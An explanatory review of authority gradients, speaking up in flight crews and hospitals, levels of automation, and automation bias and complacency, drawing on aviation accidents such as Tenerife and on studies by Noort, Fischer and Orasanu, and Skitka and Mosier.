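# Authority gradients and decisions under time pressure in teams of people and automated systems

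## Authority, automation and time: the basic ideas

An authority gradient is the difference in perceived authority between members of a team. Researchers in aviation safety coined the term to help explain why a junior pilot may notice a senior pilot's mistake but not stop it, and people in medicine and the railways now use it too. Airline crews also work with automated systems, which warn of danger, recommend an action and in some aircraft carry it out. People in such teams may have only seconds to decide whether to follow a superior, a machine or their own judgement.

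In an invented case, an airliner is descending through cloud at night towards an airport among hills. The captain is flying, and the first officer, who is second in command and has been with the airline eight months, is watching the instruments. The ground-proximity warning system, which compares the aircraft's path with the terrain below, plays the recorded warning "Terrain. Pull up." The captain says, "Continue." She has landed here about forty times, and twice the same warning was false over the same ridge. The first officer has doubts because the map display puts the aircraft slightly to the left of where he thinks it should be. If the warning is right, the aircraft must start climbing within about ten seconds to clear the ridge.

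The captain may well be right, since she knows the airport and these warnings sometimes go off needlessly. But the first officer has to weigh her rank and experience against a machine that has a map of the ground but no rank, and the time he spends doing this comes out of the same ten seconds.

### The authority gradient

The phrase "authority gradient" began as "trans-cockpit authority gradient". Writers generally credit it to Elwyn Edwards, a researcher in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment and with one another), but some cite a text of 1975 and others one of 1988. In January 2023, Antti, a contributor to a pilots' forum, reported searching for the original and finding only citations of it. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm (1999), in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*, date Edwards's research to 1972 and add that the Dutch airline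 KLM drew on it for training in the late 1970s. It therefore seems more likely that the phrase was first used in the 1970s than in 1988, but the exact year is unsettled.

A gradient is steep when the junior finds it hard to question the senior. Code7700's *Authority gradient*, a guide on a pilot's own website, attributes the steep gradient in many cockpits to the captain's legal authority over the flight and longer service. Airlines once reinforced this gradient. According to Foushee, in *Dyads and Triads at 35,000 Feet* (1984), one major airline's 1952 guidelines for checking pilots' proficiency stated that the first officer should not correct the captain's errors, though he learned this from a personal communication, not from the document itself. A gradient can be steep even when the captain isn't harsh, which is why the definition refers to perceived authority. Foushee also quotes a copilot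 who saw his captain climb through an assigned altitude of 21,000 feet and at first spoke up too softly for the captain to hear. The copilot described this captain as very approachable and attributed his own reluctance to habit.

A flat gradient, in which there is little or no difference in authority, also causes problems. The reference article *Authority Gradients* argues that most teams need some gradient because without one, roles become unclear and decisions are made late, and that a shallow gradient suits problems whose nature or solution is unclear. Psych Safety's *CAP 737*, a summary of the British aviation regulator's handbook on human factors, gives Delta Air Lines flight 1141, which crashed at Dallas Fort Worth in 1988, as an example of the danger. The handbook describes a crew so relaxed that they chatted about other things at critical moments. In the invented case, two pilots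 of equal standing who spent ten seconds debating the map would do no better than a domineering captain and a silent first officer.

In a reversed gradient, the junior person has more influence than the senior one. Robert Helmreich, a psychologist at the University of Texas, told a NASA workshop in 1979 about a complaint that a very senior first officer had tried to take over the captain's responsibilities. He said observers had noted similar attempts in several crews during a simulator study. Antti, however, calls the reversal of roles before a runway collision at Detroit in 1990 "very rare". Both accounts could be true if few such episodes end in an accident.

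Investigators tend to infer an authority gradient after an accident, from what somebody failed to do. The gradient may be a good explanation, but investigators seldom measure it. *Authority gradients between team workers in the rail environment* (2021) describes the inquiry into a derailment near Waterfall in New South Wales, where a train entered a 60 km/h curve at 117 km/h and seven people died. The driver had probably suffered a cardiac arrest. The inquiry asked why the guard had not stopped the train, and named an authority gradient between driver and guard as a contributing factor. The paper's literature review found no scientific study that had set out to test for such gradients in rail.

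### From accidents to crew resource management

Crew resource management (CRM) is training that teaches crews to use all available people, information and equipment, and to question one another. It grew out of accidents in which somebody on board often knew enough to prevent the crash. Foushee cites a worldwide review of jet transport accidents between 1968 and 1976 that found more than 60 in which a breakdown in teamwork played a significant part. In 1977 two airliners collided on a runway at Tenerife after a KLM captain had, according to the trade magazine Pro Pilot, dismissed his flight engineer's warnings. A year later a United Airlines crew spent nearly an hour near Portland, Oregon, on a landing-gear fault until the fuel ran out. US investigators faulted the captain for not accepting what his juniors told him and the flight engineer for not pressing the point. The training got its first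 name, *cockpit* resource management, at a NASA workshop in 1979. Flight Safety Foundation (1995) lists as forerunners team training in the US military in the 1950s and later courses at Pan American, United and KLM. United started the first comprehensive American programme in 1981, and "crew" replaced "cockpit" as the courses of the later 1980s turned from the individual captain to the group. Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Whither CRM?*, note that the law now requires CRM training for flight and cabin crew. Health care, among other fields, has adopted the training and its vocabulary. Soukup, Petrides and colleagues (2016), in *The anatomy of clinical decision-making in multidisciplinary cancer meetings*, warn that a steep authority gradient can arise when a senior clinician chairs the meeting, though they take the point from earlier work and did not measure it.

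### Who flies and who watches

A two-pilot crew divides its work by role as well as by rank. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches the instruments and the path, handles the checklists and radio, and must point out any departure from the plan. The captain assigns these roles before takeoff, and the first officer is often the pilot flying.

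Rank and role can therefore combine in two ways. When the first officer flies, the captain monitors, and corrections pass down the authority gradient with little resistance. When the captain flies, as in the invented case, the job of catching errors falls to the first officer, who has less authority.

Helmreich saw another problem with captains taking the controls in an emergency. In a 1979 NASA simulator study, Boeing 747 crews dealt with an engine shutdown and other failures on a flight from New York to London. In several instances, serious errors occurred when the captain took the controls while also trying to make the important decisions. Helmreich argued that because attention narrows under stress, it is especially important not to overload the leader. He also thought that a first officer may feel less responsible for the outcome once the captain takes over the flying.

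Helmreich also observed that members of a group under high stress become more dependent on their leader. If this holds for the rest of a flight crew, an emergency steepens the authority gradient when a second opinion is most valuable. He presented this to the workshop as an argument based on studies of groups in general. His own studies had mostly dealt with the navy and the space programme.

### What the machine takes over

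The level of automation is how much of a decision or action the machine takes over, from offering no help to acting alone. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised the best-known scale in 1978. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reproduces a version that Sheridan simplified in 1992, which in shortened form runs as follows:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
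4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time.
7. It acts, then always informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether the human hears of it.
10. It decides and acts alone, without regard to the human.

A single level of automation rarely describes a whole system. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed in 2000 that designers should set the level separately for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. In the invented case, the machine does nearly all of the gathering and analysis, since it collects the aircraft's position and compares it with stored terrain. It is at level 4 for choosing what to do, because it suggests one action, to climb. The pilots fly the climb themselves.

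That last gap can matter even when nobody disputes the warning. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali in Colombia although its pilots had begun to climb as soon as the ground-proximity warning sounded. They had earlier extended the speed brakes, wing panels that add drag, to descend, and they did not retract them. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction would have prevented the crash, and that it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes together. Under his proposal, the machine would only complete an action that the pilots had already chosen.

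Some US Air Force fighters have a ground-collision avoidance system that takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit terrain. It does not wait for approval, which puts it above level 5. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) credits the system with saving several lives but cautions that it may also make pilots complacent.

The same report describes a dispute over the scale itself. Critics argue that such lists lack a scientific basis, fix the division of labour in advance and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Defenders reply that the levels give an exact meaning to loose words like "semi-autonomous", and that a system can move between levels during use. The reply is persuasive as far as description goes, but a level specifies only who may act. The person at the controls may still not have noticed what the machine is doing, or may not have time to object.

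### Being hurried and running out of time

Time pressure means being short of time or feeling short of it. A time-critical window is the period in which the right action still works. The two often occur together, as in the invented ridge example, but either can occur without the other.

Inagaki describes a crew who have set up an automatic landing when the controller, because of a strong south wind, sends them to the opposite end of the runway. The new approach crosses mountains, has no equipment for an automatic landing and adds at least ten minutes. The pilots now have a lot to do quickly, but they face no fixed deadline, because with spare fuel they can ask to circle while they prepare. The United crew near Portland did face a deadline, because their fuel was limited, but they spent nearly an hour on a minor fault and seem not to have felt hurried.

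Better training or a lighter workload may ease time pressure, but a window grows only if the warning comes sooner or the response takes less time. Newer ground-proximity systems use a terrain database to look ahead along the flight path, which gives the crew a longer window than older systems did. The window can still be very short. When TCAS, the system that guards against mid-air collisions, issues a resolution advisory (an instruction to climb or descend), pilots have five seconds to begin responding. Inagaki notes that they may disregard the advisory when they are definitely sure it is wrong, but five seconds gives them little time to become sure. Where people cannot respond even that quickly, as in some kinds of cyberattack, the National Academies committee accepts that a machine may have to act by itself.

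### Yielding, postponing and trusting

"To defer" can mean yielding to the judgement of another person or a machine (deference) or postponing a decision (deferral). A first officer who keeps silent because the captain has said "continue" is showing deference. If the captain had instead said, "Let's give it a few seconds and see," that would have been deferral. Deferral always uses up some of the time available for the decision, whereas deference can be instantaneous.

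The first officer cannot defer to both the captain and the machine, because their directions conflict. Even so, deference to rank and deference to machines can go together, and the same habit of mind may lie behind both. Helmreich and colleagues report that pilots from cultures where subordinates seldom question their superiors, or where people prefer firm rules, also tended to question automation less.

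Compliance and reliance both describe only how people respond to the machine. Compliance is acting when it gives an alert, which the captain declines to do. Reliance is trusting that all is well while it is silent. Both pilots relied on the warning system throughout the descent until it sounded, very likely without thinking about it. Automation bias, the use of a machine's output in place of one's own check of the evidence, can lead to errors whether the machine is alerting or silent. Some decision aids, such as programs that read medical scans, give advice on every case, so there is no silence to trust. For these aids, researchers also use "reliance" more broadly to mean the general tendency to adopt the advice.

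A silent alarm can mislead a crew even when the equipment is working. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, the sensors may detect it at once, but on some aircraft the fire bell doesn't sound until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet or about 25 seconds have passed since V1, the speed by which the crew must have begun the first action to stop if they are to abandon the takeoff. Designers delay the bell deliberately, as part of filtering what reaches the crew. During that delay, the bell's silence is not evidence that the engine is healthy, and a pilot who treats it as evidence may be wrong.

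## How rank affects who speaks up and who is heard

In the invented case, the first officer suspects that the aircraft is too far left, and the captain has just said "Continue." Before his doubt can change the aircraft's path, he has to notice the problem, judge that it is dangerous, decide that speaking up is worth the personal risk, and choose his words. Then the captain has to hear him and act. Safety voice means speaking up about a hazard to prevent harm, and safety listening is how the people addressed respond, from acting on the warning to dismissing it. Rank can interfere at any of these steps, though there is much less evidence for some than for others.

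### Noticing a hazard and judging the risk

Juniors seem to notice about as much as seniors do. In *Speaking up about patient safety in psychiatric hospitals*, Schwappach and Niederhauser (2019) surveyed 817 staff at six Swiss hospitals. Managers and other staff reported about the same number of safety concerns over the previous four weeks, but staff who were not managers spoke up less often and kept quiet more often. The gaps were small, with averages for speaking up of 1.9 and 2.1 on a five-point frequency scale. Only 23% of those invited responded, and the survey could not count hazards that staff missed. Still, it measured noticing and speaking up separately, which accident reports rarely do.

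Rank can affect how people judge what they have noticed. Schwappach and Gehring (2014), in *Trade-offs between voice and silence*, interviewed 32 doctors and nurses from Swiss cancer units. When a senior, experienced colleague appeared to make a mistake, the interviewees began to doubt their own reading of the incident or of the harm it could do. This doubt is often reasonable. A junior doctor whose arithmetic suggests that a consultant has ordered the wrong dose also knows that someone better trained saw nothing wrong. She makes a mistake only if she gives the consultant's rank too much weight.

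Milanovich, Driskell, Stout and Salas argued in 1998 that people in cockpits tend to treat rank as a sign of general ability. They drew on status generalisation theory, which holds that members of a group make this inference from marks of status even at tasks unrelated to the status. Their results suggested that pilots expect more of a captain than of a first officer in general, not only in flying. This could lead a crew to discount a first officer's reading of the map even when he has had the better view of it. But the researchers measured only what pilots expect, so their results don't show what pilots do when a ridge is ten seconds ahead.

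### The personal cost of speaking

Many people who recognise a hazard say nothing. Bienefeld and Grote (2012), in *Silence That May Kill*, surveyed 1,751 aircrew members, who reported staying silent on half the occasions when they could have spoken up. Captains were silent least often, and first officers and pursers (the heads of the cabin crew) most often. Pursers outrank flight attendants but were silent more often, so silence doesn't simply increase as rank falls. This may be because first officers and pursers deal with the captain directly, and so would more often have to challenge the captain. The main reasons people gave for staying silent were fear of damaging a relationship, fear of punishment and operational pressures.

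The hospital staff whom Schwappach and Gehring interviewed seemed to weigh the risk to the patient against the harm that speaking up might do. For 20 of the 32, the main barrier was the fear of humiliating a colleague in front of others. More than a third worried that a patient who overheard would lose trust in the doctor. Residents (doctors in training) felt they could not go over their supervisor's head, so they found it nearly impossible to speak if the supervisor said nothing. Some kept quiet to avoid delaying a senior colleague who was in a hurry. One resident said of challenging the head of department, "I would be so worried with how to say it to him", and expected to find the words too late.

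Greater danger makes people more willing to speak up, but it doesn't always overcome their reluctance. Schwappach and Gehring describe an earlier survey of maternity staff in which the expected harm was the best predictor of whether respondents would speak up, yet 12% were reluctant even when they thought the potential for harm was high. They also describe an anaesthesia simulation in which nurses and residents challenged the senior doctor in only a few of the critical situations he created, some of which involved fatal doses.

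Surveys and interviews depend on memory, and people may remember their silences selectively. A randomised trial by Barzallo Salazar and colleagues (2014) avoided that problem by having 55 medical students assist a senior surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon encouraged some students to speak up, discouraged the others, and later made a deliberate mistake. Of the encouraged students, 82% challenged it, compared with 30% of the discouraged students. The surgeon's rank was the same for both groups, so the difference came from how the surgeon had treated them. Students in a simulation have less at stake than a resident whose career depends on the department head, so the effect could be smaller in a real hospital. But the trial is good evidence that a senior can within minutes change how willing juniors are to speak up, without giving up any authority.

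### From a command to a hint

People who decide to speak up may still soften what they say out of politeness or respect, which linguists call mitigated speech. For *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, Fischer and Orasanu (1999) gave 157 male pilots from three US airlines eight written descriptions of incidents and asked them to write exactly what they would say. In each incident, the other pilot was flying and had made an error. Captains read that a first officer had made it, and first officers read that a captain had. In one, the weather radar showed heavy rain 25 miles ahead and the pilot flying was heading straight for it. Fischer and Orasanu sorted the pilots' requests into six types.

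| Type of request | Example |
|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." |
| Crew obligation statement | "I think we need to deviate right about now." |
| Crew suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." |
| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." |
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." |

The "return" in the last example is the storm's echo on the radar. A pilot who gives this hint names the problem but leaves the captain to work out that the pilot wants to change course.

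Captains mostly wrote commands, while first officers mostly wrote hints. Both were more direct when the risk was higher, but the gap remained. Commands rose from 47% to 63% of captains' requests. Among first officers, statements that the crew needed to do something rose from 4% to 16%, though hints were still their most common choice. For actions they would take themselves, such as calling air traffic control, captains announced what they would do and first officers often asked permission. A smaller comparison with 31 women pilots found the same difference by rank and little difference between the sexes in how direct they were.

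Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse* reports that each description ended by telling the pilot what he had to achieve, such as keeping the aircraft out of the storm. The participants therefore didn't have to notice or judge the hazard, and they were in no danger while they wrote, but first officers still hinted. This suggests that rank can lead people to soften a challenge out of habit, even when they have no doubt about the problem.

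When Fischer and Orasanu had another 63 pilots rate the wordings, captains rated commands from a first officer as less effective than crew obligation statements, preferences or even hints. First officers also preferred crew obligation statements to commands from a captain, even when the risk was high. Both groups gave better ratings to requests that came with a reason, and didn't find them any less direct. Fischer and Orasanu concluded that the best wording states the action and appeals to the crew's shared responsibility. However, they had defined an effective request as one that both suited the problem and kept the atmosphere in the crew positive, which gave polite wordings an advantage. The captains also read each hint on paper, with nothing else to attend to. With a scripted challenge, such as the two-challenge rule, the junior doesn't have to choose the words.

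### The collision at Tenerife

On 27 March 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 stood at the end of the foggy runway at Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife while a Pan Am 747 taxied towards it on the same runway. According to the official Spanish report, the KLM captain, a senior instructor at the airline, began to open the throttles before the crew had any clearance. When the first officer pointed this out, the captain stopped and told him to request clearance.

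Rank had caused no harm up to this point, because the first officer had noticed an error and said so plainly, and the captain had listened. The controller then read out the route the aircraft should follow after takeoff, but did not give permission to take off. While the first officer was reading the route back, the captain released the brakes. The first officer finished by telling the tower they were "at takeoff", which the controller seems to have understood as ready to go. The controller told KLM to stand by just as the Pan Am crew said they were still on the runway. The transmissions overlapped, so the KLM crew heard mostly a loud whistle.

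A few seconds later, the controller asked Pan Am to report when the runway was clear, and the Pan Am crew agreed. The KLM flight engineer heard this and asked whether the Pan Am aircraft was clear, then asked again when the captain didn't catch the question. The captain answered with an emphatic yes. Neither the engineer nor the first officer objected further, and about 13 seconds later the aircraft collided, killing 583 people.

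The engineer noticed the hazard and spoke up twice, but he asked a question instead of telling the captain to stop. The captain answered without checking with the tower, and the crew said nothing more. The Spanish investigators suggested, only as a possibility, that the captain's prestige might explain the silence, since his colleagues would have found it hard to imagine such an expert making so large an error. That explanation is plausible, but the Dutch authorities, in their comments on the report, put more weight on the misunderstanding between the crew and the tower. Fog and overlapping transmissions also contributed heavily to the accident. If the captain's rank mattered, it was mainly because one confident answer from him was enough to end the discussion.

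### What 172 cockpit recordings contain

In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) used cockpit voice recorder transcripts from many accidents to study whether juniors usually speak up beforehand, which one collision can't show. They found 372 transcripts in three online databases and kept 172 after removing duplicates, files they couldn't retrieve and transcripts that were not in English. The accidents took place between 1962 and 2018 and killed 11,001 people. Noort and colleagues analysed the 14,128 conversational turns that a captain, first officer or flight engineer had spoken, counting everything one person says before another begins as one turn.

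Research assistants marked each turn as safety voice if the speaker raised a danger or expressed concern. Routine talk, such as reading a checklist, did not count. They then scored the response in the next three turns as 2 for immediate action, 1 for verbal agreement, 0 for no response and −1 for disagreement or another negative reply. In a companion paper, *Cockpit voice recorder transcript data* (2021), Noort and colleagues explain that the assistants trained by coding the same transcripts and discussing their differences. The check of their agreement on safety voice used only two transcripts and gave a coefficient of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement.

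Crews voiced a concern in all but two of the accidents, Air India flight 182 and TAM flight 3054. A bomb destroyed the Air India plane, so its crew may have had nothing to notice. On average, about 14% of the speaking turns in a transcript contained a safety concern.

The findings of Noort and colleagues may not refute the idea that accidents happen because nobody speaks up, because a single remark was enough for an accident to count as one in which somebody did. The remark could come from anyone in the flight crew, including the captain, at any point in the transcript. Their examples include the United flight that ran out of fuel near Portland. The first officer's "We can't make anything" counts as safety voice, and the captain's order to declare an emergency counts as immediate action, the highest score. By then the engines were failing and no airport was within reach. A crew could therefore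 have stayed silent until it was too late for speaking to help and still be recorded as having spoken up.

The responses were better than the paper's title might suggest, since it says that speaking up "is not enough". They averaged 0.89, a little below verbal agreement. Listening was good throughout in 82 accidents and repeatedly poor in 33. Noort and colleagues call the responses favourable in their results but write in the discussion that crews "often ignored or rejected" concerns. Both descriptions are defensible, because the poor responses were concentrated in about a fifth of the accidents. On Kalitta flight 808, the flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the others were looking for a strobe light near the runway. On TWA flight 514, the first officer said "I hate the altitude jumping around", which Fischer and Orasanu would presumably class as a hint. His captain, who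 was trying to see the ground, did not respond. In both cases the captain may have been too absorbed to take in the warning, and rank may have played no part.

Noort and colleagues also report that juniors got poorer responses than captains, and that listening improved after about 1981, when CRM training began to spread. They describe both findings as highly significant, but these need checking because the printed test values (F = 1.345 and F = 1.685, each with one degree of freedom for the comparison) would normally be consistent with chance. The degrees of freedom may be a misprint. The finding that poor listening was associated with less safety voice doesn't have this problem, but it explains only about 4% of the variation between accidents.

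A more basic limit, which Noort and colleagues acknowledge, is that a sample made up only of accidents leaves out the flights on which speaking up prevented one. Suppose first officers object to a dangerous approach on 1,000 flights, and on 990 of them the captain breaks off the approach and lands safely later. If the other ten crash, the sample will contain only the ten objections that failed. Speaking up would look useless, although it worked 99% of the time. To learn how often it works, researchers would also need recordings from near misses and ordinary flights, which airlines guard closely.

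### Power distance and national culture

Some writers, including the journalist Malcolm Gladwell in 2008, have argued that accidents are more likely where national culture discourages people from questioning their superiors. The usual measure is the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's power distance index, which gives higher scores to countries where people more readily accept that power is shared unequally. Noort and colleagues cite earlier research that linked higher scores with higher accident rates, but that research compared countries and did not examine what crews said to one another.

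The study gave each flight the power distance score of the country where the airline was registered, and found no overall link between the score and safety voice. The link depended on rank. As power distance rose, juniors spoke up less and captains spoke up more. For a junior, a rise of 50 points, about half the scale, cut the odds that a given speaking turn contained safety voice by about a third. But captains listened to juniors no worse where power distance was high. If culture had an effect, it seems to have made juniors more hesitant without making captains more dismissive.

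Fischer and Orasanu found that captains and first officers differed less in how they worded requests in Europe than in the United States. They had expected the opposite, because attitude surveys had suggested that US cockpits were less hierarchical. The 376 pilots from three European countries responded to the same incidents as the American pilots. European captains hinted more than American captains, and European first officers gave more commands than American first officers. In one of the three European groups, first officers switched to mainly giving commands when the risk was high. Fischer and Orasanu suggest that surveys may record what pilots think is proper or likely, whereas written requests show how they would challenge a captain. However, the written requests are also only statements of what pilots would do, not records of what they did in flight.

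Critics such as Brendan McSweeney object that a single score per country hides how much people within it differ. This objection is especially strong here because Noort and colleagues did not know the pilots' nationalities and applied scores from 2015 to accidents as far back as 1962. Noort and colleagues reply that random errors of this kind would tend to hide a real effect, so the true effect may be larger. That is fair, but it doesn't rule out that differences between countries in wealth, aircraft or airport equipment explain the result. The result is a reason to take culture seriously as a possible influence on juniors, but a poor basis for predicting how a particular first officer will behave.

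The historical trend also doesn't show whether CRM worked, or whether it worked better in some cultures than in others. Noort and colleagues had predicted that safety voice before accidents would become more frequent after CRM arrived, but it became less frequent, and it fell most steeply in countries with low power distance. They suggest that crews need to repeat themselves less when captains listen the first time, or that the training prevented the accidents in which speaking up would have worked, so these never entered the sample. Either could be true, but airlines adopted the training at different times, and over the same decades most cockpits lost the flight engineer, one of the people who might have spoken up.

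### Silence or poor listening

The argument that silence is the main failure rests on how often people admit to keeping quiet. Bienefeld and Grote's aircrews kept quiet half the time, and Noort and colleagues report that people in earlier research had raised only about 44% of their concerns. Flight Safety Foundation reported that US investigators asked for assertiveness training after a 2009 crash in which a first officer did not press the captain to break off an approach. The investigators wanted first officers to practise voicing their concerns and captains to practise supporting them.

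Noort and colleagues argue that the larger problem is what happens after somebody speaks. In the accidents they studied, how much the crew spoke up about safety was unrelated to how badly the aircraft was damaged, while poor listening was associated with worse damage. That link was weak, however, and nearly all the aircraft had suffered substantial damage or worse. Noort and colleagues also contrast the 44% with their own finding that almost every crew spoke up, but the two figures measure different things. The 44% is a share of concerns, while theirs is a share of accidents with at least one remark, so a crew that voiced one concern out of ten would count as having spoken up.

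The trial with medical students suggests that failures to speak up and failures to listen are hard to separate, because people who expect a poor reception are less likely to speak. Complete silence before an accident appears to be rare, but late, vague or abandoned warnings may be common, and a study that only records whether anyone spoke will miss them. Current evidence doesn't show which failure causes more accidents, but the captain has some influence over both.

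Researchers also need a better account of what good listening is. A listener who disagrees may be right. After birds disabled the engines of US Airways flight 1549 in 2009, a controller suggested returning to the airport. The captain refused and landed on the Hudson River, and everyone survived. The scale that Noort and colleagues used would score such a refusal at −1, below ignoring the controller altogether. To avoid this, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool*, judge listening by whether the listener engages with the concern. Their tool has four categories for engaging with it:

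- implementing what the speaker asks;
- declining it after understanding it;
- questioning the speaker;
- elaborating, which means adding information about the problem.

Two further categories cover failures to engage: dismissing the concern, and token listening, in which the listener agrees but then acts otherwise.

The tool also records what happens when the first attempt fails. The speaker may escalate by repeating the concern more forcefully, or a third party may amplify it. In one near miss, an Air Canada crew had lined up to land on a taxiway where four aircraft were waiting. Their first warning was close to a hint. They told the controller they could see some lights on the runway and asked him to confirm their clearance. He told them the runway was empty. A United pilot on the taxiway then said outright that the aircraft was heading for the taxiway, and the controller ordered the Air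 Canada crew to abort the landing.

Pandolfo and colleagues tested the tool on 110 transcripts of accidents and near misses, each coded by three people. Overall agreement was good, at 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it was only 0.19 to 0.24 for declining, dismissing and token listening. One coder found 2 cases of declining, while the others found 51 and 72. These responses were rare, so the coders had little practice, and token listening is often recognisable only from what happened later. The tool is therefore least reliable for the responses that matter most to the argument about rank, which require coders to distinguish a captain's considered refusal from a dismissal.

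## Why operators follow a machine's advice or ignore it

In the invented case, the captain ignored the ground-proximity warning because two earlier warnings over the same ridge had been false. Another captain might have climbed at once without checking the map. Whether either response is right depends on how reliable the machine is and what else the crew can see. Psychologists have studied both responses, usually with one person working alone at a simulator.

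### Two errors and the routes to them

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A crew makes a commission error if it shuts down a healthy engine because the display shows a fire message. It makes an omission error if it doesn't notice the aircraft drifting off its altitude, despite a visible altimeter, because no alert has sounded. In both examples, the crew could have found the right answer by checking other available information. Following a machine's bad advice is not automation bias if the pilot has no other information to check.

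The simplest explanation for these errors is that operators want to save effort. "People like to take short cuts," the psychologist Linda Skitka told a reporter for Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). Checking five gauges takes work, and the machine's answer is usually right. Attention can also drift when operators aren't trying to save effort. If an alert panel monitors the gauges, the operator can look at something else, and may end up watching the panel instead of the gauges.

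People may also share responsibility with the machine, much as they do with colleagues. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on several of these studies, Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski. People in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for an object as they did alone, and made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes. Skitka suggests that an operator treats the computer as another member of the group and likewise makes less effort.

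Operators may follow a machine's advice because they believe the machine is a better judge than they are. A pilot whose gauge contradicts the computer may begin to doubt the gauge, much as junior staff doubt themselves when a senior colleague seems wrong.

This last route differs from the others because the operator has seen the conflicting evidence and discounted it. Experiments have found people who do this, people who never look, and people who look at a contradictory reading without taking it in. A reminder to check the gauges should help only those who weren't looking.

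### A false fire warning in the simulator

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly a simulator with a modern computerised cockpit. According to Aviation Today, the route was Los Angeles to San Francisco and the displays were very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers programmed the engine display to give a false fire warning. Beforehand, they reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

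Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, yet on a questionnaire afterwards they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Shutting it down could be defended, since an airliner flies safely with one engine out and a crew that leaves a real fire burning may lose the aircraft, but the pilots did not make that defence.

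Some pilots may have thought they had seen signs besides the machine's advice. Mosier and colleagues report that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" cues they had expected but that were not there. This is a problem for investigators who interview accident survivors, because a pilot may sincerely report a check that never took place.

Mosier and colleagues also told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they searched the data afterwards. Feeling accountable may make pilots careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

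A larger gap in the experiment is that no pilots flew the same flights without automation, so nobody can tell how much of the error the automation caused. Aviation Today mentions another study that did compare equipment, probably the 1992 simulator experiment on checklists by Mosier, Palmer and Degani. Among crews with paper checklists, 25% shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose checklist sensed the aircraft's state automatically.

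### What an aid adds and what it costs

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) directly compared students working with and without an automated aid. Each of the 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the symbol on the map passed a marker, the student had to press the right button. For half the students, the aid announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid was not completely reliable but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

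The session contained 100 events. The aid was right about 88, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The following table is calculated from the averages in Skitka's NASA report.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no warning | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
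| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. This figure is a share of the opportunities to make the error, though later accounts sometimes report it as a share of the people. Only one student with the aid followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. Students without the aid received no instructions, so they could not make this error, and the totals imply that the researchers counted those six events as correct for them.

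Users of the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled well and about six fewer on the rest. A student who always followed it without looking at the gauges would have scored 88, above the unaided average of 83.7. Following the aid without checking it was therefore sensible for anyone who could not do both jobs thoroughly. Students who also checked it against the gauges could in principle have earned a perfect score, because the gauges were never wrong.

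Overestimating the aid's reliability cannot be the main explanation, because the students put it at about 82% when it was really 94%. The aid also did not free much attention for other work, since students who had it tracked the target no better than those without it and reported as much effort.

The idea that students used the aid to share responsibility fits the results better. The more strongly students agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility, the more wrong instructions they followed, with a correlation of 0.66 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was 0.59 for the belief that the aid improved accuracy. But the students answered these questions after the task, so those who had relied heavily on the aid may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

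In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka varied the training. Some students were told that they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they must. Another group was taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. That group followed 2.6 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 for students told only that they could check. Neither telling students that they must check nor displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction had a reliable effect. None of the training reduced omission errors, perhaps because when the aid misses an event, there is no instruction to make people suspicious.

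### How complacency grows

Researchers used to treat automation bias and complacency as separate problems. Complacency is giving a machine, or the raw data behind it, less attention than the job requires because it seems to be working well. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, argued that the two overlap and that attention links them. Their model runs in steps:

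1. An operator develops a tendency to watch a particular system less closely. How strong it is depends on the system, including its reliability and level of automation, and on the person, including their trust in it and attitude to technology.
2. The situation determines whether this tendency affects behaviour. A heavy workload, competing tasks or tiredness make it more likely.
3. The operator then looks at the raw data less often, or looks without thinking about what it means.
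4. As a result, the operator has an incomplete picture of what is happening. This has no visible consequence while the machine is right.
5. When the machine is wrong, the operator makes an omission or commission error.

An operator's initial tendency to rely on the machine then changes with experience. It grows with each uneventful hour, because the operator has skipped a check and nothing bad has happened, and weakens after a noticeable failure. Reliable equipment may therefore make an operator less careful, and least prepared when it finally fails.

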